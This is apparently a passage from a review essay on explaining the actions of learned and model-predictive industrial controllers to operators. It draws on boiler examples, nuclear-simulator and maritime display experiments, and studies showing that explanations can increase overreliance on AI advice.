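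Some policies are also too complex for a readable tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports fitting trees with up to 1,024 end points to ten neural policies. On simple tasks, such as driving a weak car up a hill, the tree scored as well as the original policy. On a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the original 8,898. On a two-legged walker, the scores were 1,815 and 3,917. Even if it copied the policy perfectly, a tree with 1,024 end points would be hard to use during a shift. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) uses much smaller trees, with 3 to 31 tests, and brings their performance closer to the original policy's by adding tests only where they help most. It assumes that trees with fewer tests are easier to interpret, but does not check this with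 readers.

### Policies that people can read

If a small decision tree controls the plant well, engineers can replace the neural network with it. The explanation is then faithful because the rule shown on the screen is the one that controls the plant.

Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, searched directly for readable policies. The three, who worked at Siemens, argue that industry experts are more willing to install a learned controller they can understand. Some of their policies are short equations, and others are sets of fuzzy rules. Each fuzzy rule applies to some degree, and the action is an average of the rules' outputs weighted by those degrees. The search algorithm generates many candidate policies, tests them on a model of the system learned from recorded data, and keeps improving the best ones. It does not experiment on the real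 system, which would be dangerous in a power station.

One study compared three methods that produce readable policies with two classical methods and three that produce unreadable policies. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the readable policies did it well. In the same study, an equation learned from records of people trying to balance a real pole worked at the first attempt.

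For the boiler, an equation might read

change in feedwater = (steam flow − feedwater flow) − 0.5 × level

which gives (550 − 500) − 0.5 × 20 = 40 kg a minute, or 8%. An operator could check this by hand, and could work out in advance that the controller will respond to a mismatch in flow before it responds to the level.

Pole balancing is far simpler than most plants. With many inputs, a fuzzy rule that includes all of them becomes unreadable, so Hein and colleagues also developed a method that selects the inputs that matter. They count a policy as interpretable if it belongs to a class they consider readable, and don't test whether people understand it. The equation shows exactly what the controller does, but not why the factor should be 0.5.

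### Asking a language model

Few operators would know whether to ask for a Shapley value or a decomposed Q-value. A large language model can take a question in ordinary words, run the right tool and describe the result. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a decision tree to the policy and bases the written explanation on the tree.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a wider set of tools, which calculate SHAP values, split the expected reward by goal and time, and simulate alternatives. The system has five parts, each a language model with its own instructions. A coordinator picks the tool and its settings. A coder writes any program the tool needs, such as one that splits the reward into parts. An evaluator checks whether the program does what the user asked, a debugger suggests corrections, and an explainer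 describes the finished charts.

An alternative can be a specific action, a different controller, or a style of control. Suppose the boiler operator asks why the controller didn't raise the feedwater more gradually. The system would smooth the original settings with

new setting = previous new setting + α × (original setting − previous new setting)

With α = 0.3 and an original setting of 540, the feedwater would go from 500 to 512, then 520.4, then 526.3 kg a minute. The tool would simulate this and compare the two levels. The language model converts "gradually" into a value of α, so the operator needs to see that value.

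The researchers tested the system on a simulated set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. They wrote 90 questions, and with a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of them to the right type of tool, compared with 88.7% for the smallest model tested. GPT-4.1 also extracted the tools' settings correctly every time. In one example, the level in one tank first moved the wrong way, and the user asked why the controller didn't do the opposite to prevent this. The simulation showed that the opposite action would help that tank but make the same problem worse in another, and the written answer explained that the pumps affect both.

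The 97.5% measures whether the system chose the right tool, not whether its explanations were true. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, from a handful of examples, without operators or any other users. They also report correcting an error in their SHAP code after producing one of the published charts. The correction changed the numbers only slightly, but it illustrates the risk that a language model can describe wrong numbers just as fluently as correct ones.

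A language model can also be the controller. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), a model recommends control settings and provides a log of its database queries, a sample of the data it retrieved and a short rationale. A person can check the queries and the data, but the rationale is harder to rely on because a plausible reason may not be what determined the setting.

### Why MPC is easier to explain

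An MPC program calculates each action from a written model, objective and limits, so software can recover much of the reason for an action from that calculation.

Suppose an MPC program controls a boiler's feedwater, and its limits require the water level not to fall below −25 mm in the next ten minutes. The program raises the feedwater by 8%, which takes the predicted level to exactly −25 mm. The solver returns a multiplier for each limit, often called a shadow price, which is how much the objective that the program minimizes would fall if the limit were relaxed by one unit. A positive multiplier for the −25 mm limit indicates that this limit restricts the solution. To confirm this, the software removes the limit and solves the problem again. The program now raises the feedwater by only 4%, and the predicted level falls to −55 mm. The operator can read that the extra 4% is there to keep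 the level from falling below −25 mm ten minutes from now.

A learned policy usually has no list of limits to inspect or remove. A penalty for low levels may have shaped thousands of its parameters during training, but when the policy acts, it just turns inputs into an output. Engineers could change the reward and retrain, but they would then be explaining a different policy.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) presents an explanation system for MPC built on these ideas. It combines multipliers and repeated solutions with a map of physical causes and patterns from past data, and a language model writes up the result. In one example, a greenhouse controller turned on the heating at 05:30. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around a single decision, attributed this to the current low temperatures inside and outside, leaving out the forecast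 that made the heating necessary. The new system included the forecast, explaining that without heating the greenhouse would cool to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its 18 °C minimum.

The same example contains a mistake that could mislead an operator. The explanation calls 18 °C a safety limit, but in the paper's full description of the controller, 18 °C is the bottom of the comfort band and the safety limit is 14 °C.

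Naagarajan and colleagues scored greenhouse explanations against reference answers written by people. Their system got 0.478 out of 1, compared with 0.311 for LIME and 0.304 for SHAP. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the system's explanations 3.08 out of 5 for usefulness. The raters agreed little with one another, though most preferred the system to LIME and SHAP. The researchers say that the method requires access to the optimization problem, and they leave learned controllers to future work.

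A large model predictive control (MPC) program can be hard to follow even though its equations are written down. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) notes that operators may think a program is malfunctioning when it is working correctly, for example when it responds to conditions in a downstream unit that they don't watch. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) describes plant staff searching through large tables to find out why a controller is cutting the feed rate. Operators who get no satisfactory answer may switch off the whole controller.

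Siang, who is affiliated with a Canadian refinery, and O'Connor developed a method for the part of the program that picks the most economical steady targets. In this calculation, each limit that the plant is pressed against uses up one variable that is still free to move. The method works out which variable goes with which limit. It starts from

λ_j = Σ_i c_i [G⁻¹]_ij

where λ_j is the shadow price of limit j, c_i is the cost of moving free variable i, and G contains the effect of each free variable on each limited measurement. With one variable and one limit, this reduces to c/g: relaxing the limit by one unit lets the variable move 1/g units, and each is worth c. With several, each term in the sum is one variable's contribution. The software scales these contributions and pairs each limit with one variable so that the pairs fit best overall.

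Siang and O'Connor calculated the pairs for every minute of 200 days on an industrial controller with 30 adjustable variables and 63 measurements. One variable held the same measurement at its upper limit 99.4% of the time. A screen could therefore highlight a pair that is rare or that the designers didn't intend. For example, if steam in a distillation column is suddenly paired with the pressure drop, the column might be flooding. These pairs have no agreed correct answer, so the researchers could judge them only by whether they made engineering sense.

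Some researchers apply SHAP to MPC instead. *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology* (Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2024) trained a neural network to imitate an MPC program on a simulated reactor, then explained the network. The attributions matched the physics when the feed concentration changed. But this method describes a copy of the controller and loses the advantage of written limits. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) notes that explaining an imitation may lose critical information, and applies the attribution directly to the MPC program.

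### The same explanation for a right and a wrong action

In another case, steam demand never jumps, but a faulty steam flow transmitter reads 550 kg a minute when the true flow is still 500. The drum level really is 20 mm high. The learned controller receives the same two inputs as before, so it again raises the feedwater by 8%. This time the action is inappropriate, because the drum already holds too much water and is now gaining 40 kg a minute.

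The Shapley values are +10.5 for steam flow and −2.5 for level, the same as when the action was right, because they depend only on the policy, its inputs and the background data, and none of these has changed. The attribution is perfectly faithful in both cases, but an operator with no other information could not tell them apart and would have a d′ of 0 on pairs like this. The sensitivities, the table of goals and the readable equation would also be the same. MPC has this problem too. Any faithful explanation of the program's actions in the Nanjing accident would have been based on the same false argon reading.

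An attribution can still help by pointing the operator to the reading that matters. A real jump in steam demand should lower the pressure, so a steady pressure would be a reason to doubt the transmitter. But the operator has to know this already, because the chart looks the same whether the reading is true or false.

An operator can test a forecast against later measurements. Here the forecast starts from the same false reading, so it predicts that the level will fall from +20 mm to +2 mm in two minutes, but the level rises by 6 mm a minute and reaches +32 mm. The 30 mm gap is easy to see if the screen shows the prediction beside the measurement. Even if the feedwater stayed at 540 kg a minute, the high alarm would still be more than 11 minutes away. In a faster process, the plant might trip before the operator could see that the prediction was wrong.

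## What control room displays have done for operators

Researchers have tested several displays with licensed nuclear operators, ship navigators and other professionals. The displays show what the automation is doing, and some also show why. These tests are the best available evidence on whether trained people supervise a controller better when they have more information about it on screen.

### From tables of numbers to pictures

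Operators had trouble following MPC long before plants used learned controllers. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied how operators worked with MPC. They used a cognitive task analysis, a structured study of what people need to notice, understand and decide in their job. Displays at the time showed tables of numbers spread over several pages. Guerlain and colleagues found that these tables did not effectively help operators monitor MPC, diagnose problems or control it.

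A small invented example shows why. Suppose an MPC program runs the boiler and its screen displays this table:

| Measurement | Now | Predicted | Low limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam pressure, bar | 41.2 | 41.4 | 38 | 42 |
| Drum level, mm | −18 | −25 | −100 | 100 |
| Oxygen, % | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2 | 5 |

To find which limit will restrict the program first, the operator has to calculate the gap between each prediction and its nearest limit, then compare that gap with the width of the allowed range. The gap is 15% of the range for pressure, 38% for level and 7% for oxygen, so oxygen matters most. If each row were a bar with a marker, the operator would see this without arithmetic. The industrial controller that Siang and O'Connor analyzed had 63 measurements, which would fill several pages of such a table.

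The Elucidator's designers applied two principles to this problem, representation aiding and workspace management, which Guerlain (2002) explains in *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies*. Representation aiding means drawing important relationships, such as the distance to a limit, so that people perceive them with little mental effort. Workspace management deals with the work of using the screens, such as opening windows, moving between pages and entering commands. A better layout would save operators from having to remember a number from one page while looking for another.

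Guerlain recommends two further strategies that would suit a learned controller. The first is to let operators propose their own solutions, which the software compares with the automatic one, much like the contrastive forecast for the boiler. The second is to let operators set temporary alerts. For example, before the three o'clock start-up, the boiler operator could ask for a warning if the pressure falls below 39.5 bar. The operator could then use knowledge that the controller lacks without watching the pressure all afternoon. Guerlain cautions that none of these strategies is foolproof.

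Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation much less complex to operate and help people understand it better. Their paper is a design case study, so it is better evidence of the old displays' faults than of how much more accurately operators judged control actions with the new ones. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (2020), Ranjan and Kaisare still found few studies that tried to quantify operators' difficulties with MPC. To measure these difficulties, they built a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator, nine measurements and nine valves. The testbed records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers. Its MPC screen again lists the program's actions in a table, so researchers could also use it to compare tables with other displays.

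Ranjan and Kaisare also report two common reasons that earlier researchers heard for operators switching MPC off. The program's move differed from the operator's own, or the operator didn't understand it. Both are good reasons to provide an explanation, but neither means the program was wrong. A display could therefore satisfy these operators and keep the program on without helping them recognize when they should switch it off.

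### Automation that people can see into

Designers call the general principle transparency, a word with two opposite meanings. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) separate them in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory. "Seeing-into" transparency, the meaning used here, lets operators observe the automation's goals, activities, limits and effects. "Seeing-through" transparency means that the automation works so smoothly that people don't notice it.

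Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when designers choose the second kind for the wrong system. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier models and sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The company left the software out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' transition training because it expected the software to work reliably in the background. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor reported a steep climb that wasn't happening, and the software pushed the nose down. The pilots tried to counteract it but couldn't see what the system was doing or why.

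The faulty steam flow transmitter in the boiler example creates the same kind of problem. Skraaning's 2024 slides, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, class this as a systemic automation failure rather than an elementary one such as a programming error or a loss of power. The slides' list of systemic failures also includes automation that hides a failed component, which Bainbridge feared in 1983.

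Hiding automation can be reasonable. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation. Similarly, the boiler operator hardly needs a running account of the simple loop that matches air to fuel. But the operator does need more information about the firing rate, because they are expected to notice when the controller has set it wrongly.

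### Three levels of information

The best-known model of what to show operators is Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), which Jessie Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An "agent" here is automation that pursues goals with some independence. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the model's three levels. Level 1 covers the automation's goals and proposed actions, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are. Designers usually make the levels cumulative, so a level 3 display contains all three.

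For the boiler's 8% increase in feedwater, the display might read:

| Level | Information on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Raising feedwater from 500 to 540 kg a minute to control drum level |
| 2. Reasons | Steam flow has risen to 550 kg a minute, which outweighs the high level reading |
| 3. Projected outcomes | Level expected to fall from +20 mm to about +2 mm in two minutes, and to −25 mm in ten |

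If the steam flow transmitter is faulty, only the third line gives the operator something to check against later readings.

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on SAT and found the evidence too weak to guide design, partly because researchers applied the model inconsistently. They assigned the same kind of information to level 2 in one display and to another level in the next, and sometimes to two levels of a single display. Two experiments on "level 2" may therefore have tested different things.

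The results were also uneven. The model predicts that performance improves with each level, but it only sometimes did. Workload mostly didn't change significantly. Trust rose convincingly in one experiment, but in another only during some blocks of trials. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Skraaning and colleagues add that a control condition without any of this information would have tested the model better. Most of the experiments also involved military tasks such as directing unmanned vehicles, which have little in common with running a boiler.

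Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion in a broader review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They collected 17 studies from safety-critical fields, eight of which used SAT, and found an overall trend toward better situation awareness and performance, usually without extra workload. The two reviews are compatible because telling people more about automation may often help even if SAT's three levels don't predict how much each addition will help.

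Neither review offers much evidence from professionals. In 12 of the 17 studies, the participants were students or other people without expertise in the task. Four studies used people with relevant experience. Two of these tested ordinary car drivers, one tested airline pilots, and one tested licensed nuclear operators.

### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

The study most relevant to plants is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). It reports three experiments in which licensed nuclear crews ran a full-scope simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

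The first two dealt with automation that acts on individual components or small groups of them. Jamieson and Skraaning define the types in their slides. Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe at that moment. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep measurements within operating values, and protections keep them within safety-critical ones. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. A large plant has many such devices, and an operator may see a valve close without knowing which device closed it.

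Operators using the conventional displays had to infer what the automation was doing from its effects on the plant. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the components involved. Additional displays let operators follow particular controllers and programs in detail, and the system also gave spoken messages. In the first experiment, these messages covered only what had happened, such as which piece of equipment had failed. In the second, some crews also heard why it had failed.

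The third was the 2009 start-up experiment from the lumberjack debate, in which the automation carried out the operating procedures. Crews in the transparent condition had two extra displays for the automation, which showed its current step, upcoming actions, past and ongoing activity, and any alerts. The other crews had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's measurements.

The results, as van de Merwe and colleagues summarize them, were:

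| Effect of transparency | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference | Better when messages gave causes | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | Lower | No difference |
| Response to upsets | Faster | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing process deviations | Better | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the task's goals | Better | Better | No difference |

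The first two experiments are good evidence that displays can help real operators. The participants were licensed, the simulator reproduced a whole control room, and the crews' performance improved on several measures, as did their self-reports. The faster responses and better detection are harder to attribute to confidence than the situation awareness scores, which came from a self-rating questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. In one study they reviewed, transparency improved people's answers to questions about the situation but not their self-ratings.

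The evidence from the first experiment is weaker than it appears in the table, and weaker than the evidence from the second. Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two Halden experiments that appear to be the same ones. They report a clear effect of the display on the joint performance of operators and automation only in the second experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning have reanalyzed many of the older Halden experiments, and a new analysis with different measures could well find benefits that the original one missed.

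The crews in the 2002 paper faced two types of automation malfunction. Wickens and colleagues found that Jamieson and Skraaning's lumberjack experiment lacked this kind of failure. If the two Halden papers describe the same work, transparency helped licensed crews when the automation itself malfunctioned.

The spoken causes may have made the second display better, but this is uncertain because the researchers had also concluded from the first experiment that the display needed specific changes. A learned controller can rarely provide causes of this kind. An interlock follows written logic, so a message can truthfully state that the interlock blocked a pump because the water level was too low. For a learned policy, the software has to compute an attribution or a forecast instead, and neither is as simply related to the cause.

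### Why the third display did not help

In the third experiment, the crews with more information about the automation noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have had the capacity to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues also cite the experiment as a case of transparency overloading operators and distracting them from their main task.

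The other crews may have had an accidental advantage, because they could follow the automation only through its effects and so had to keep looking at the plant. The volunteers with an AI adviser in the simulated formaldehyde plant shifted their attention in a similar way.

It is tempting to conclude that transparency works for simple automation and fails for automation that runs the whole plant. Skraaning and Jamieson do advise caution in extending the principle to the second kind. But at least three things changed between the second experiment and the third:

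- The automation took over whole procedures instead of operating single components or small groups.
- The information moved from the plant displays to separate ones.
- The crews were unfamiliar with automation that took active control of the whole plant.

Any of these could explain the result. The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which already made its design complicated. To separate the explanations, researchers could have all crews practice with the automation, then show the same information to some crews beside the plant measurements and to others on a separate page.

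Which of these experiments a learned controller most resembles depends on how much it controls. The one at the ENEOS Materials distillation column adjusts two valves, which is close to the component-level automation in the first two experiments. The system at the Kawasaki refinery adjusts 13 valves at once, so its operators are in a position closer to that of the crews in the third. They may be worse off than those crews in one respect, because the nuclear automation followed procedures that a licensed crew would know, and a display could list the remaining steps. A learned policy has no such list because it chooses each action afresh from the latest measurements.

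Until somebody runs the comparison, it is safer to put information about the controller where operators already look. On the boiler, a small mark beside the steam flow reading could show that this input did most to raise the feedwater. An operator who notices the mark is already looking at the reading that most needs checking. A separate page with a bar chart would give more detail but draw the operator's eyes away from the drum.

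Explanations also take time to read. If the boiler operator spent ten seconds on an explanation of each of the controller's 480 actions, that would take 80 minutes, a sixth of the shift. A fair test of a new display should therefore include faults unrelated to the controller, such as a leaking boiler tube. If operators with the display understand the controller better but miss the leak more often, the display may have made the plant less safe.

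Skraaning and colleagues propose what they call translucent automation for systems too complex for operators to understand fully. Operators would get a simplified rationale, enough to justify relying on the automation, without a complete account of how it works. Most explanations of learned controllers would fit that description. But the proposal is only a sketch. A simplified rationale can also persuade operators to rely on the automation whether or not its action is appropriate, as the unchanged attribution for the faulty transmitter showed.

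### Ship navigators and the cost of reading reasons

A more recent experiment measured the benefits and drawbacks of giving operators a system's reasons. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system that automatically steers a vessel away from collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe explains in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that the system is meant for ships that people supervise remotely.

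Navigators helped design the displays before others tested them. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed to avoid collisions, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators.

The displays in the experiment had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The researchers created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and measured the navigators' situation awareness, their workload and how long they took to understand the system's decisions and plans.

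More transparent displays improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic made everything harder, but navigators who could see the system's reasoning still understood it well. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning, so Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with such displays where time is short.

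The extra time matters more when the process moves fast. If an explanation added half a minute to the boiler operator's diagnosis while the drum was losing 20 mm of level a minute, the attentive operator's margin before the trip would shrink from 2.5 minutes to 2. A better diagnosis may justify that, but the operator who waits for the alarm has no margin to lose. A display could show the action and the expected outcome first and keep the reasons one click away, so that operators can read them when they have time.

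The navigators' better awareness is a benefit, since nobody can judge a maneuver without knowing what the system intends. But awareness of the system's reasoning is partly knowledge of what the display contains, so it is unsurprising that showing the reasoning improved it. The measures also don't show whether navigators would have rejected a bad maneuver.

### Better decisions or fewer checks

Six of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' 2022 review came closer to testing whether people reject bad actions, because participants had to evaluate proposals from automation. Three of the six found that, with more transparency, people made better use of correct proposals and rejected incorrect ones more accurately. This suggests that they became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, since people who had only become more willing to accept would have accepted more of both. One of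 the six found no such effect. The tasks included choosing which unmanned vehicles should defend a base. Such a proposal stays on the screen while a person compares it with stated criteria such as speed and fuel. A boiler operator, however, has to judge a feedwater change while the drum level keeps moving, and usually has no list of criteria to check it against.

The airline pilots, also in this group, acted as ground staff who had to find another landing site for aircraft that couldn't reach their destination. They had to check diversions recommended by an automatic planner. With more transparency, they did less to verify the recommended plans. The number of checks alone can't show whether the display already gave them what they would otherwise have looked up, which would be an improvement, or whether the reasons on the screen made the plans seem sound enough to accept unchecked, which would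 be overreliance.

Transparency may make operators too ready to agree with automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. When the automation is usually right, greater dependence alone raises accuracy. *Transparent Automated Advice* also mentions research in which transparency made people use automation less accurately, because they became biased toward agreeing with it. So a plant that tests a new display should count the inappropriate actions that its operators accept, as well as the appropriate ones.

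The Halden researchers have begun a new series of experiments on automation that goes wrong. According to Skraaning's slides, single operators run a simulated small modular reactor in scenarios where automation hides a fault in the plant, keeps operating toward its goals without detecting that equipment has failed, or works against another automatic system. The experiments examine how such failures affect operators and which kinds of support help them. An operator supervising a learned controller could face any of these situations, and the display would then have to help the operator question automation that appears to be working normally.

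## When explanations improve judgement and when they only persuade

An explanation can change an operator's decision in two ways. It may give the operator something to check, such as a steam flow reading to compare with the pressure. Or it may just make the controller seem competent, so that the operator accepts the action without checking anything. Both can make operators accept more good actions, but only the first helps them reject bad ones. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to include bad advice. Few of the display experiments with professionals did. Most experiments that include it use online volunteers who take an AI system's advice on one-off choices.

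### Explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. If an AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. But if a system labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader has to read on to discover that the reviewer thought the film was terrible, even though the highlight may correctly show what influenced the system. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

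Fok and Weld compared this thesis with 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 results, the explanation did not allow verification and the pair did not do better. In three, the explanation did not allow verification but the pair did better, though it also did better with only the AI's advice and confidence score. In the other five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair did better. The fit is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been reported.

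An attribution can occasionally expose an error. For example, a doctor should be suspicious if a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom works. A system can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the special effects. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the person may reject a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch. The boiler's faulty steam flow transmitter is an example of the first problem, because a good operator would also add water if the steam flow had really risen.

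### What a check costs

An explanation that can be checked doesn't help people who don't check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit of being right. In earlier experiments, explanations had mostly left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

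In five experiments with 731 people in all, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were harder, but not when they were easy, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld accept much of this, and expect that highlighting 90% of the correct path would still help because it makes the rest easy to check.

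For the boiler, a rough version of the same reasoning is that a check is worth making if

p × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is inappropriate, L is the loss that a successful check would prevent, and k is the cost of the operator's attention. In the earlier example, 5 of 950 actions in steady running were inappropriate, so L has to be at least 190 times k. During the start-up of a large steam user, 15 of 50 were inappropriate, and L needs to be only about three times k. An operator who skips most checks in steady running may therefore be behaving sensibly. An explanation that shortened a check from 30 seconds to 5 would divide both thresholds by six.

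### Charts that make wrong advice more convincing

Two experiments from 2026 used bar charts much like the attribution chart for the boiler. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026) asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI system, and about half also saw a chart of SHAP values. The researchers tampered with some of the system's inputs so that its advice was wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

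Matschak and colleagues were most interested in harmful switches, in which a participant gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice. Participants who saw the charts rated the system as somewhat more transparent. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was linked to harmful switches:

| Link from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
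| Through more trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the system more responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the system equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it clearer usually trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were linked to more harmful switches. In total, clarity was linked almost as strongly to harmful switches as to helpful ones (+0.174 for helpful switches). So people who found the system clearer changed their minds more often, whether or not the advice was right.

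This account of how explanations persuade is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers assigned only the charts at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, and someone who generally likes AI might score high on all three. The correlation between the charts and harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200.

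The second experiment gives more direct evidence. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants from 0 to 100% after seeing each applicant's CV and an AI system's score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade, but the bar for that grade was strongly negative. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the bar with the CV on the same page.

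The charts had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't, while the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Participants with charts also felt they understood the system better. About 40% of participants had experience as recruiters, and accounting for this did not change the result.

Hunsicker and colleagues found this effect in an exploratory analysis, after the data had not supported their prediction that charts would make errors easier to notice, so it needs to be replicated. Participants could still distinguish the scores to some extent, moving an average of 27 points away from inaccurate ones and 15 points away from accurate ones. But the result suggests that a verifiable explanation may not be enough, because the charts gave people the means to find the error and apparently made them less inclined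 to look for it.

In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement compared with no explanation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered explanations to push people toward particular decisions, and participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

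### Charts or conversation

An operator who can question a language model may understand a controller's action faster than one who must interpret charts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Its 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper does not describe them as working drone operators. Each participant reviewed 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones, and the system was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another had a dashboard of charts, and a third could ask a language model about the same evidence.

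| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers changed when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants were more accurate with either kind of explanation (last row), but they could have gained most of this accuracy just by agreeing more, because a person who agreed with all 20 verdicts would have been right 70% of the time. The middle rows are consistent with this, since people with explanations followed more right advice and also more wrong advice.

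Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard, but the group that used it kept the fewest right answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers discouraged people from inspecting the evidence. The comparison between the two interfaces is less certain than the effect of having explanations at all, because each group had about 19 people, each person saw only six wrong verdicts, and the statistical tests covered the three groups together.

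### Brief glances and first answers

People may also read much less of an explanation than its designers assume. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, studied 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

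The participants were not necessarily careless, because the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and nobody had much reason to read on. When the AI disagreed with them, they took about twice as long and switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. This shows some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

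Highlighted data, bar charts and written text gave the same information, but only the charts and text made people significantly more likely to switch to the advice. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%), so the text persuaded most of them but barely helped them tell right advice from wrong.

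An older remedy for overreliance is to have people decide before they see advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods made people reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice. Participants in the studies of car prices, drone alerts and student dropouts all answered before seeing advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. These analyses included no group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show whether deciding first helped. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it, so deciding first could cause some underreliance.

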